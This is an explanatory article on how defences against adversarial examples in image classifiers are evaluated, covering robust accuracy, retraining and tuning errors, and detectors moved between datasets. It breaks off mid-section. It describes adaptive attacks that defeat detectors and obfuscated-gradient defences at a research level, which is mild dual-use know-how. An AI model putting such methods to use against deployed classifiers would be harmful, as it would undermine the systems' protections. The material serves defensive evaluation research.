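# Testing defences against adversarial examples on new datasets: released models, retraining and what the results measure

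## Defences, defended models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker alters its pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. A defence is a procedure meant to make a model resist such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences into three approaches: training the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, adding a second classifier that detects and rejects them, and cleaning the input before it reaches the classifier.

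Most defences involve training, which makes them awkward to test on new data. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a published defence protects a classifier of X-ray images, but the defence's inventors trained models only on small photographs of animals and vehicles. No defended model for X-rays exists, so the evaluator has to train one, either by running the inventors' code on the new data or by reimplementing the defence from the paper. If an attack on this model succeeds easily, the defence may be weak or the evaluator may have trained the model badly, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

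*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a public leaderboard and a library of downloadable defended models, but it covers only the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in the catalogue, 118 of them for CIFAR-10. Published code is often hard to use. Carlini, Rando and their co-authors collected 211 defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of manual effort. Missing instructions for training a new model were among the common reasons. They add that these failures are not evidence of mistakes in the papers, since often they could not get the old software to install. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detection methods and could not get code for seven of them, even after writing to the inventors.

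### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, because the attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write this limit as $D(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ in their guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where $D$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Others are ℓ2, the straight-line distance, and ℓ0, the number of pixels changed.

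RobustBench sets ε to 8/255 under ℓ∞ for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in an image by up to eight steps. The right ε depends on the dataset. According to the 2019 guidelines, people can often still read a handwritten digit after ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. An evaluator who tests a defence on a new dataset therefore has to choose a new ε as well as train a new model.

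The limit on changes is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and may, for instance, only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. The guidelines recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in cryptography too.

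Attackers with full knowledge of a defence can design an adaptive attack, one made for that particular defence. Most strong attacks use the model's gradient to find the small pixel changes that would most increase its error. A defence can scramble the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so that standard attacks fail and the model looks safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Four of the seven had been reported as robust on CIFAR-10, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples and does not scramble gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

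### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

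The bracket equals 1 when the model's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is over every allowed change δ, so an input scores 0 if any one of them makes the label wrong.

Nobody can check every δ. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidate images has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for a harmful δ and returns the best one it finds. If the model mislabels the resulting image, it has certainly failed on that input. If it labels the image correctly, a better attack might still have succeeded, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mathematical certificates can supply a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, especially for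 models not trained for certification.

Combining attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an input as broken when any of the attacks breaks it. If two attacks each leave a model with 60% accuracy but break no inputs in common, only 20% of the inputs survive both, so the accuracy to report is 20%. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

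The choice of attack can change a model's measured robustness considerably. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for released ImageNet models under two attacks, with the same 1,000 images and the same ε. One model scored 48.4% under a 100-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Other attacks can lower a model's score further than AutoAttack does, so the RobustBench leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% in that column, after evaluators added adversarial examples made against the older model it was built from.

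Corrections of this sort can change the ranking. A model called MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack figure on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, but a further attack lowers it to 73.10%, which puts another model first with 73.71%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so still names MeanSparse as the most robust model. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a further attack also lowers another MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%, and it loses its two-point lead.

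### The other figures in a defence paper

Robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy, because a model that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless. The undefended model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best-known early adversarially trained model, from 2018, has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the current leader has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

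The measured loss of clean accuracy from a defence depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The fair comparison is with a matched baseline, an undefended model trained with the same data, architecture and effort. Over the 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, Bunzel found an average loss of 12.0 percentage points against the best undefended classifier on record, but 7.6 against undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel looked up published accuracies instead of training baselines, and had to use a related architecture for about half of the 186 models. Leaving out those approximate matches reduces the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0.

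Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempted adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's goal. For untargeted attacks on inputs the model initially classifies correctly, this carries the same information as robust accuracy. The 2018 model just mentioned loses 43.1 of its 87.1 points, so the attack success rate is a little under 50%. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always reach 100%, so the more useful measure is how large a change it needed. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao, 2017) explains why reported success rates can overstate the true ones. Strictly, an adversarial example should still look to a person like its original class, but no program can check that, so experimenters count any altered image the model mislabels. Some of the altered digits in Cao's experiments no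 longer looked like the original digit, so the true success rates were lower than the reported ones.

Evaluating a detector requires a different pair of numbers. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so moving it can make either one look good on its own. Overall accuracy is also inadequate because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags an ordinary image, or worthless if it flags nearly everything. They ask for the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole curve of one rate against the other.

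### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on retrained defences comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its standard form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers commonly take these in at about 224 pixels square. One input is 784 numbers on MNIST, 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and roughly 150,000 on ImageNet.

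Classification also gets harder from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The ordinary classifiers that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 reached 99.3%, 95% and 78.0% accuracy respectively, and the best ImageNet accuracy in Bunzel's records is now 91.0%. Robustness is harder to compare across datasets. The models in Bunzel's count average 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet, but the ImageNet attacker has half the ε, so this gap understates the difference. Errors on ImageNet can also matter less, because its classes include many breeds of dog and confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman is hardly a security failure. Athalye and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks on ImageNet, with target classes picked at random.

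MNIST is the dataset to be most wary of. Training on it takes little compute, and researchers have often tested their defences on nothing else, but Carlini and Wagner found that defences tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10.

### One defence, many defended models

Every figure so far belongs to a defended model, which is one trained network (with its detector or filter, if it has one) with fixed weights and settings, for one dataset. The defence is the procedure that produced the model. Papers and headlines tend to attribute the figure to the defence, but one defence can produce models with quite different figures. RobustBench lists five CIFAR-10 models from a single 2021 paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Their best known robust accuracies range from 56.66% to 66.56%, depending on the size of the network and the extra training data. The defence's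 inventors trained all five on the same dataset. An outsider who trains a sixth model on other data gets one more result from the same procedure, and has less practice with it.

Kinds of defence differ greatly in how much the outsider has to train. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced defensive distillation, which trains one network on the dataset and then a second on the first one's output probabilities. Cao's region-based classification leaves the base classifier (the ordinary model that a defence wraps, monitors or modifies) unchanged and takes a majority vote of its predictions at random points in a small region around the input. MagNet, an input-cleaning defence that Cao also describes, passes each image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images.

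| Kind of defence | What it must fit to the dataset | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The detector's weights, and the threshold above which it flags an input | Carlini and Wagner |
| Defensive distillation | All the weights of the distilled network, and of the first network that supplies its labels | Papernot and colleagues |
| Region-based classification | The size of the region; the base classifier stays unchanged | Cao |
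| Adversarial training | All the weights of the classifier, against attacks within a chosen ε | Athalye and colleagues |
| Input cleaning | The generative model or autoencoder that rebuilds the image | Cao |

At one end of the table the evaluator fits a single number, though even that number does not carry over: Cao's method settled on a region size of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, a factor of fifteen. At the other end are adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, some of which have more than 100 million weights. A few defences fit nothing at all. One of the ten that Carlini and Wagner tested just blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, and anyone can apply it to any dataset in a line of code. (It did not work: an attacker who knew about the blur needed no larger changes than before.)

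## How retraining changes what a result measures

A blur filter is the same on every dataset, but a defence that involves training produces a new model each time someone runs it. Write such a model as

$$f=D(S,A,h,s),$$

where $D$ is the defence, $S$ the dataset, $A$ the architecture (the layout and size of the network), $h$ the hyperparameters and $s$ the seed. Hyperparameters are the settings that the person training the model chooses, such as the learning rate, the length of training or the size of Cao's region. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights and the order of the images. An evaluator can only attack $f$, but most readers want to know about $D$.

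### The effect of a defence on a dataset

Let $B$ stand for the ordinary training that produces matched baselines. The effect of $D$ on $S$ at a given ε is then

$$\Delta_D(S,\varepsilon)=\max_h\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(D(S,A,h,s))\big]-\max_h\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(B(S,A,h,s))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. In words, it is the expected robust accuracy of well-tuned defended models minus that of well-tuned matched baselines. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 an undefended model has almost no robust accuracy, so there the second term is close to zero. It matters more when ε is small, or when $B$ is a rival defence instead of ordinary training.

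Robust accuracy is a minimum over everything the attacker might do, and the formula takes the maximum of this over everything the trainer might do. Nobody can finish either search. A single experiment can easily both overstate the defence because the attack is weak and understate it because the training settings are poor.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, set up the problem in much the same way, but they average over the outcomes of the hyperparameter search instead of assuming that it finds the best settings. Their average describes the performance to expect from a particular search on a particular budget, which is what someone about to train a model needs to know. Performance at the best settings is the better measure of whether a defence can work at all.

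### Four errors in one measurement

Suppose the evaluator trains one defended model on $S$ and attacks it. The measured robust accuracy is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}=\mathrm{RA}^{*}-T-I+N+W,$$

where $\mathrm{RA}^{*}$ is the average for well-tuned models, $T$ the loss from poor tuning, $I$ the loss from mistakes in the implementation, $N$ the noise from the seed and the choice of test images, and $W$ the overestimate from a weak attack. $T$ and $W$ cannot be negative. $N$ can have either sign, and so in principle can $I$, though a bug seldom makes a model more robust. The baseline has its own four errors, so the measured effect is

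$$\hat\Delta=\Delta-(T_D-T_B)-(I_D-I_B)+(N_D-N_B)+(W_D-W_B).$$

Tuning errors can be as large as the effects that defence papers report. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tabulated the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that training ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that few papers discuss, varied by a factor of five, and a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. They warn that such losses "may be mistakenly ascribed to the methods themselves". Experience only partly protects against this, as *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) found that even experts' accuracies can differ by as much as 5% because of how they tune.

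Implementation errors are harder to quantify. Carlini and colleagues regard the source code as the definitive reference for a defence, since an eight-page conference paper can rarely specify everything. They also mention that re-implementing the defences for the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients took five times longer than evaluating their security. Having the code helps, but it may not work. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tried to run the official code of 20 image defences, some of them for privacy or watermarking. Fourteen worked, and six had bugs that they could not repair. They accepted a reproduction if it came within 3% of the published result, which is a sensible allowance for run-to-run variation but a large one when the effect being measured is 10 points.

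Noise gets the most attention, perhaps because it is the easiest error to reduce. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose undefended CIFAR-10 models differed by more than 1% in test accuracy, and traced nearly all of this variation to the limited number of test images. Adversarially trained models need their own measurements. Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. Training with several seeds averages out part of $N$ but does not reduce the other errors. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes models that differ only in their seed as a small and biased sample of what an architecture can produce.

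The error from testing with a weak attack can outweigh everything else. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with 15 existing ones, most of them forms of fast adversarial training, which saves time by making each training example in a single gradient step. On PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the N-FGSM method scored 18.84% under a ten-step gradient attack and 1.90% under AutoAttack.

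### A new dataset is also a new task

Even without these errors, an evaluation on a new dataset would measure something different. Teymourian and colleagues used an ε of 8/255 almost throughout, but cut it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, because larger changes might have been visible or altered the true class. Robust accuracy on TissueMNIST is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even for the same defence and network.

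The score a model can get by always giving the same answer also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, it is 10%. PathMNIST's classes are unequal, and several of the models that Teymourian and colleagues trained on it always chose the most common class and scored 18.64%, with or without an attack. N-FGSM's 18.84% is only 0.2 percentage points higher.

The same tuning mistake can also do more harm on one dataset than on another. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. Training to the end left robust accuracy 8.2 points below its peak on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points below on ImageNet, where ε was half as large. An evaluator's training habit that does modest harm on the original dataset could therefore severely weaken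 the model on a new one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator retrains a published defence on chest X-rays, chooses a small ε, and measures 36% robust accuracy. A matched baseline scores 32%, a figure assumed to be exact for simplicity. The defence appears to add 4 percentage points. This difference could arise in three ways.

| | Good defence, badly trained | Weak defence, well trained | Failed mechanism, weak attack |
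|---|---|---|---|
| Average of well-tuned defended models | 42 | 36 | 32 |
| Poor tuning | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation mistakes | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlucky seed | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak attack | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| **Measured robust accuracy** | **36** | **36** | **36** |
| Matched baseline | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Measured effect | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| True effect | 10 | 4 | 0 |

In the case of the good defence, the evaluator copied the learning rate from CIFAR-10, misread a step in the paper, drew an unlucky seed and stopped the attack too early. The defence's true effect is 10 points. If a reviewer then asks for a stronger attack and the evaluator runs one, the measured robust accuracy drops to 33% and the apparent effect to 1 point. The stronger attack gives a more accurate measurement of the trained model's robustness but a less accurate estimate of the defence's effect.

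The defence with the failed mechanism relied on some regularity in photographs that X-rays lack. No choice of settings would make it work, and its 4 points come entirely from the weak attack. This cannot be seen from the measured 36%. Extra seeds would not reveal the problem with the badly trained defence either. Ten more runs with the same learning rate and the same misreading would average about 37%, with a narrow error bar that would make the result look reliable.

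Varying the settings is more informative, and Teymourian and colleagues did this for several of the rival methods on PathMNIST. When they halved the size of the gradient step that N-FGSM takes during training, its score under the ten-step attack rose from 18.84% to 37.08%, so much of its low score was due to a tuning error. The same change lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%, so the published setting was reasonable for CIFAR-10, the dataset it came from. GradAlign, another fast method, never scored above 8.65% at any of five settings, and ZeroGrad never scored above 16.42%, which fits a failure of the methods' mechanisms much better than a tuning error.

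Teymourian and colleagues infer that no value of ZeroGrad's main hyperparameter, which runs from 0 to 1, can give a robust model, but their results do not quite prove this. The score was still rising at 0.90, the highest value they tried, and they varied no other setting in their table. ZeroGrad probably does not work on PathMNIST, though it might with a different learning rate or a longer run.

### Who gains from poor retraining

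An attack looks stronger when its target is weaker. When researchers retrain a defence in order to break it with their own new attack, tuning the defence well can only make their headline result worse. This can bias the results without any dishonesty, because researchers will look for a bug that makes their attack fail, but have no reason to look for a bug in the defended model that makes the attack succeed.

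Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on models known or designed to be insecure, to check that it works at all. Attacking a defended model that was badly retrained unintentionally repeats that test. Breaking the model shows only that the attack works, which is much less than researchers presenting a new attack usually want to claim.

In a defence paper the error instead favours the new defence, because its inventors tune their own method carefully and retrain the rivals with default settings, which makes $T_B$ larger than $T_D$. The standard example is TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, from a model that had been stopped early. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training had an error of 51.4% when run to the end but 43.2% when stopped at its best point, which removed TRADES's advantage. Both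 stopping points were chosen using the test set, so the 43.4% and 43.2% figures are both optimistic. Pang and colleagues later retrained TRADES with better settings and got what was then a new best result under AutoAttack, so the original TRADES model had been undertrained as well as the baseline.

*SORA* is a recent and more careful case. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of their method's three hyperparameters on PathMNIST, where its score ranges from 19.90% to 46.85% depending on the settings. The values they chose give 45.56%. In the main comparison, the competing methods kept settings from earlier papers, and N-FGSM trailed by 26.7 points. After the search described above it trailed by 8.5, so most of the gap was due to tuning. Another competing method, ELLE, comes within 1.4 points at its best setting, though it takes twice as long to train. The new method still scores highest, and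 the paper discloses all of this.

The same pattern appears across machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* described it in 2018, citing a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new architectures but that came from better tuning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found that, for image classification with little training data, a properly tuned baseline clearly beat the baselines in the original papers. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), new methods for choosing input variables almost always win in their own papers but do less consistently well in independent tests. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim, who found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to solve partial differential equations faster with machine learning had under-reported the numerical baselines.

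The largest recent count comes from machine learning on graphs, where *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a figure already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the better figure closed at least half of the method's gap to the best known result. The 67.1% should be discounted somewhat, because one poor result in a long table is enough to count a paper, and the pipeline may have merged results from different test protocols. Among individual results, the rate was 29.6% on the worst dataset and lower where a public leaderboard made the best figures easy to look up.

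One response is to train every method under identical conditions. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) re-implements over twenty fast adversarial training methods with the same architectures, learning-rate policies and data, so no inventor can favour their own method with a better schedule. But this does not make $T$ equal, because a common setting will be close to the best for some methods and far from it for others. The best step size for N-FGSM differs between two datasets, and there is no reason to expect one schedule to suit all of these methods.

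### Three different claims

People say that a defence "is broken" when they mean quite different things, and the claims need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a particular released model can be broken. Adversarial examples that fool its exact weights within the stated threat model show this, and anyone with the model can check them. The claim holds whether or not the defence's inventors trained the model well, but it does not automatically extend to the defence. Pang and colleagues warn that benchmarks built on released models can underrate effective methods, because the inventors may have used poor settings. Still, if a paper's robustness figure was measured on that model, the attack refutes the figure.

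To claim that a training recipe fails on a dataset, an evaluator has to specify the recipe, including the code and either fixed settings or a procedure for choosing them. With fixed settings, a few seeds, a strong attack, a suitable ε and a matched baseline may be enough. If the recipe includes tuning, the evaluator has to do the tuning and also needs some evidence that the code works, such as a reproduction of the published result on the original dataset. One well-tested success is enough to show that a recipe can work, but however many settings fail, an untested one might still succeed.

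Failed training runs alone cannot show that an idea can never work, because that claim covers every architecture and setting, including untried ones. It needs an argument, which is sometimes simple. For example, the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so no defence can be robust at larger distances. More often, the argument identifies what the defence depends on and shows how to bypass it in any model built that way. The 2018 work on obfuscated gradients was persuasive because its explanation did not depend on how well anyone had trained a particular network.

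### Is a defence that is hard to retrain a bad defence?

A practical reader may argue that tuning error is part of the result, because if a competent outsider cannot get a defence to work on new data, then it does not work on that data. Teymourian and colleagues make this argument about fast adversarial training. They say that a method that needs several runs to find workable settings is no longer fast, and that its users might as well have run the slower multi-step version once.

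Some rough arithmetic supports them. Fast adversarial training computes about two gradients per batch of images, one to make the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. The ten-step version computes about eleven. The search over N-FGSM's settings on PathMNIST covered seven combinations, or about fourteen units of work against eleven, and still ended with a mediocre model. For a defence whose selling point is low cost, difficulty of retraining really is a defect. (The slower version may need tuning too, so the comparison is not quite as bad as it looks.)

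The objection also applies to a hospital that has to train on its own scans with one engineer and a small budget, and to a company that retrains every month as its data change. Both need to know the performance to expect from a given search on a given budget, which is the quantity Bouthillier and colleagues define. A defence that adds 10 points after two hundred training runs but nothing after five doesn't help the hospital if it can manage only five.

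The argument for counting tuning effort against a defence fails for someone who can download a model already trained for the dataset in question, since the inventors have done the tuning. It is weak for a large developer that trains one model and serves it to millions of people, because two hundred runs may be a small part of the budget. It also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether an idea is sound, because training recipes improve. Plain adversarial training gained about 8 points on CIFAR-10 once people learned to stop it earlier, a fix that requires no extra training and that every later user can apply.

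Even where the objection holds, it excuses only the tuning error. Bugs in the evaluator's code and weak attacks are not properties of the defence. If the obstacle was an instruction missing from the paper, better documentation would remove it. An evaluator who wants to count difficulty against a defence should therefore report how many settings they tried and try the same number on the baseline. A single run with settings borrowed from another dataset is weak evidence of what the hospital's engineer could achieve in a week.

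## Detectors moved from one dataset to another

A detector is harder to move to a new dataset than most defences because an evaluator has to train both the detector and the base classifier it monitors. Mistakes in either can lower the detection rate. A detector can also fail because it relies on a pattern that exists only in the images its inventors used. In several cases, researchers have identified such a pattern and shown where it came from.

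### Building a detector

The usual procedure has four steps. The evaluator trains a base classifier $f$ on the dataset $S$, then runs an attack $A$ on it to turn ordinary images into adversarial examples. Next comes the suspicion score $s$. Some detectors get it from a second network trained to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. Others compute a statistic, often from the activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates between its input and its output. Finally the evaluator picks a threshold $\tau$ using ordinary images kept out of training. The detector flags an input $x$ when

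$$s_{f,A,S}(x)>\tau .$$

The score has subscripts because it depends on the classifier, the attack and the dataset. Some detectors fit their score to ordinary images alone, without using an attack, but the score still depends on the classifier and the dataset.

Detectors depend strongly on the classifier even when the dataset stays the same. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained detectors on one classifier's activations, then replaced it with another classifier for the same task. They measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5. Over three datasets and three pairs of classifiers, reused detectors averaged 0.299, and detectors trained afresh on the new classifier averaged 0.840. The 0.299 average somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the layer sizes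 in one pair did not match, so the reused detector received its input through untrained random layers and scored 0.141. But even between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which belong to the same family, reuse gave only 0.444 in one direction and 0.311 in the other.

The 0.840 may also be too low. On CIFAR-10, each fresh detector had five rounds of training, on at most 2,560 images per round. The paper's own method, which adapts an old detector to the new classifier, also had five rounds, but some of its components had already had ten rounds on the old classifier. It averaged 0.877 overall, and part of that lead could come from the extra training.

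Detectors trained on adversarial examples also depend on the attack used to generate those examples. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses three datasets, trains a separate detector for each attack in its standard test. A harder test trains the detector on PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. An evaluator who moves a detector to a new dataset has to choose the training attack again, because an attack that was strong on the old dataset may produce poor training examples on the new one.

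The threshold is the easiest part to get right. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) give a simple rule for setting it in *A Few Large Shifts*. They score $n$ held-back ordinary images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. For 999 images and a 5% target, this is the 950th score. In their test, a 5% target produced 5.58% false positives on fresh images. The rule assumes that future images resemble the held-back ones. When the images changed severely, the old threshold flagged too many of them. Resetting it on the new images, which needs no adversarial examples or training, brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% for five kinds of change.

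### Ten detectors, seven of them rebuilt

In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the seven detectors that had no public code, and they tested several detectors on datasets absent from the original papers. Many of those papers had relied on quick attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. Carlini and Wagner used their own iterative attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label.

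They began with an oblivious attacker, who fools the base classifier without knowing that a detector exists. Any useful detector should pass this test, yet six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed. The table gives the results for eight of them. (The other two are the blur filter and a method that compresses the input before classifying it.)

| Where the score comes from | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
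|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at 40% false positives |
| A second network that takes the image | 98% accuracy | 70% detected at 40% false positives |
| A second network that takes activations | Not designed for MNIST | 81% detected at 28% false positives |
| Linear tests on activations (first test only) | 62% detected at 37% false positives | 56% detected at 40% false positives |
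| Principal components of the image | Works | No detectable difference |
| Kernel density of activations | Works | 80% of adversarial examples look more natural than the originals |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images |

Grosse and colleagues proposed the extra class, and Gong and colleagues proposed the second network that takes the image as input. Neither team claimed its detector worked on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner count the 40% false positive rate as a failure in itself, but their retraining could have caused it. Their versions caught nearly all the simple attacks on MNIST, so a serious bug is unlikely. But they don't describe searching for settings that would suit CIFAR-10, and neither original team had supplied any.

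The stronger evidence against these two detectors comes from MNIST, where the rebuilt versions worked well until the attacker took them into account. The adaptive attack on Gong's detector treats the two networks as one. Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$ out of $N$, and let $Z_D$ be the detector's raw score, positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner define

$$G_i(x)=Z_i(x)\ \text{ for } i\le N,\qquad G_{N+1}(x)=\big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\max_{j\le N} Z_j(x).$$

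As long as the largest class score is positive, the extra entry is the largest exactly when the detector flags the image. Any image that $G$ assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and an ordinary attack on $G$ will find one. Grosse's detector already has the extra class, so it can be attacked directly. Both attacks succeeded every time. The mean ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 on the unprotected classifier to 2.26 for Grosse's detector and 2.31 for Gong's. Poor training is not a plausible explanation, since both detectors caught 98% of the oblivious attacks.

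Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes activations from inside the classifier, is the most doubtful case. Its inventors had proposed it for CIFAR-10, so the dataset had not changed, and Carlini and Wagner reproduced its 99% detection rate on simple attacks. But they found it "very difficult and highly sensitive" to train. They tried different optimisers, hyperparameters and starting weights, and their best version detected 81% of the examples from their own attack, with a 28% false positive rate. They attribute the drop from 99% to the stronger attack, which probably explains most of it. But a detector this sensitive could also have good settings that they missed and its inventors, with more practice, would have found. The 81% is therefore best read as a minimum for what the method can do against an oblivious attacker.

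This objection applies less to their adaptive attack on Metzen's detector. The attack used the same combined function $G$, which an attacker can write down for any second network with usable gradients, and it defeated the detector completely. The mean change rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes remained invisible. Better training might have forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the attacker could still have used this method.

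Li and Li's detector changed the most in the move. They proposed it for ImageNet, where it applies a series of linear tests to the activations at successive layers and rejects an image if any test flags it. On an older attack, the first test had caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different networks and their own attack, and the first test then flagged 37% of ordinary images on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. If each test independently flagged 37% of ordinary images, five tests together would flag $1-0.63^5$, or about 90%. The full series flagged 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

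This result is weak evidence about how the detector performs on ImageNet. The dataset, network, attack and people doing the training had all changed, and Carlini and Wagner do not report reproducing the original 80%. They point out that other work had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack. That is a good reason to doubt the detector, but it concerns the base classifier, and the detector's linear tests might still fit ImageNet activations better than they fit those of a small digit classifier. An adaptive attack on a detector trained for ImageNet would have been more convincing.

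### Failures with a cause in the data

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses principal component analysis, which expresses each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The first patterns account for most of the variation among the training images and the last for almost none. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples have unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result on MNIST and then looked for the reason.

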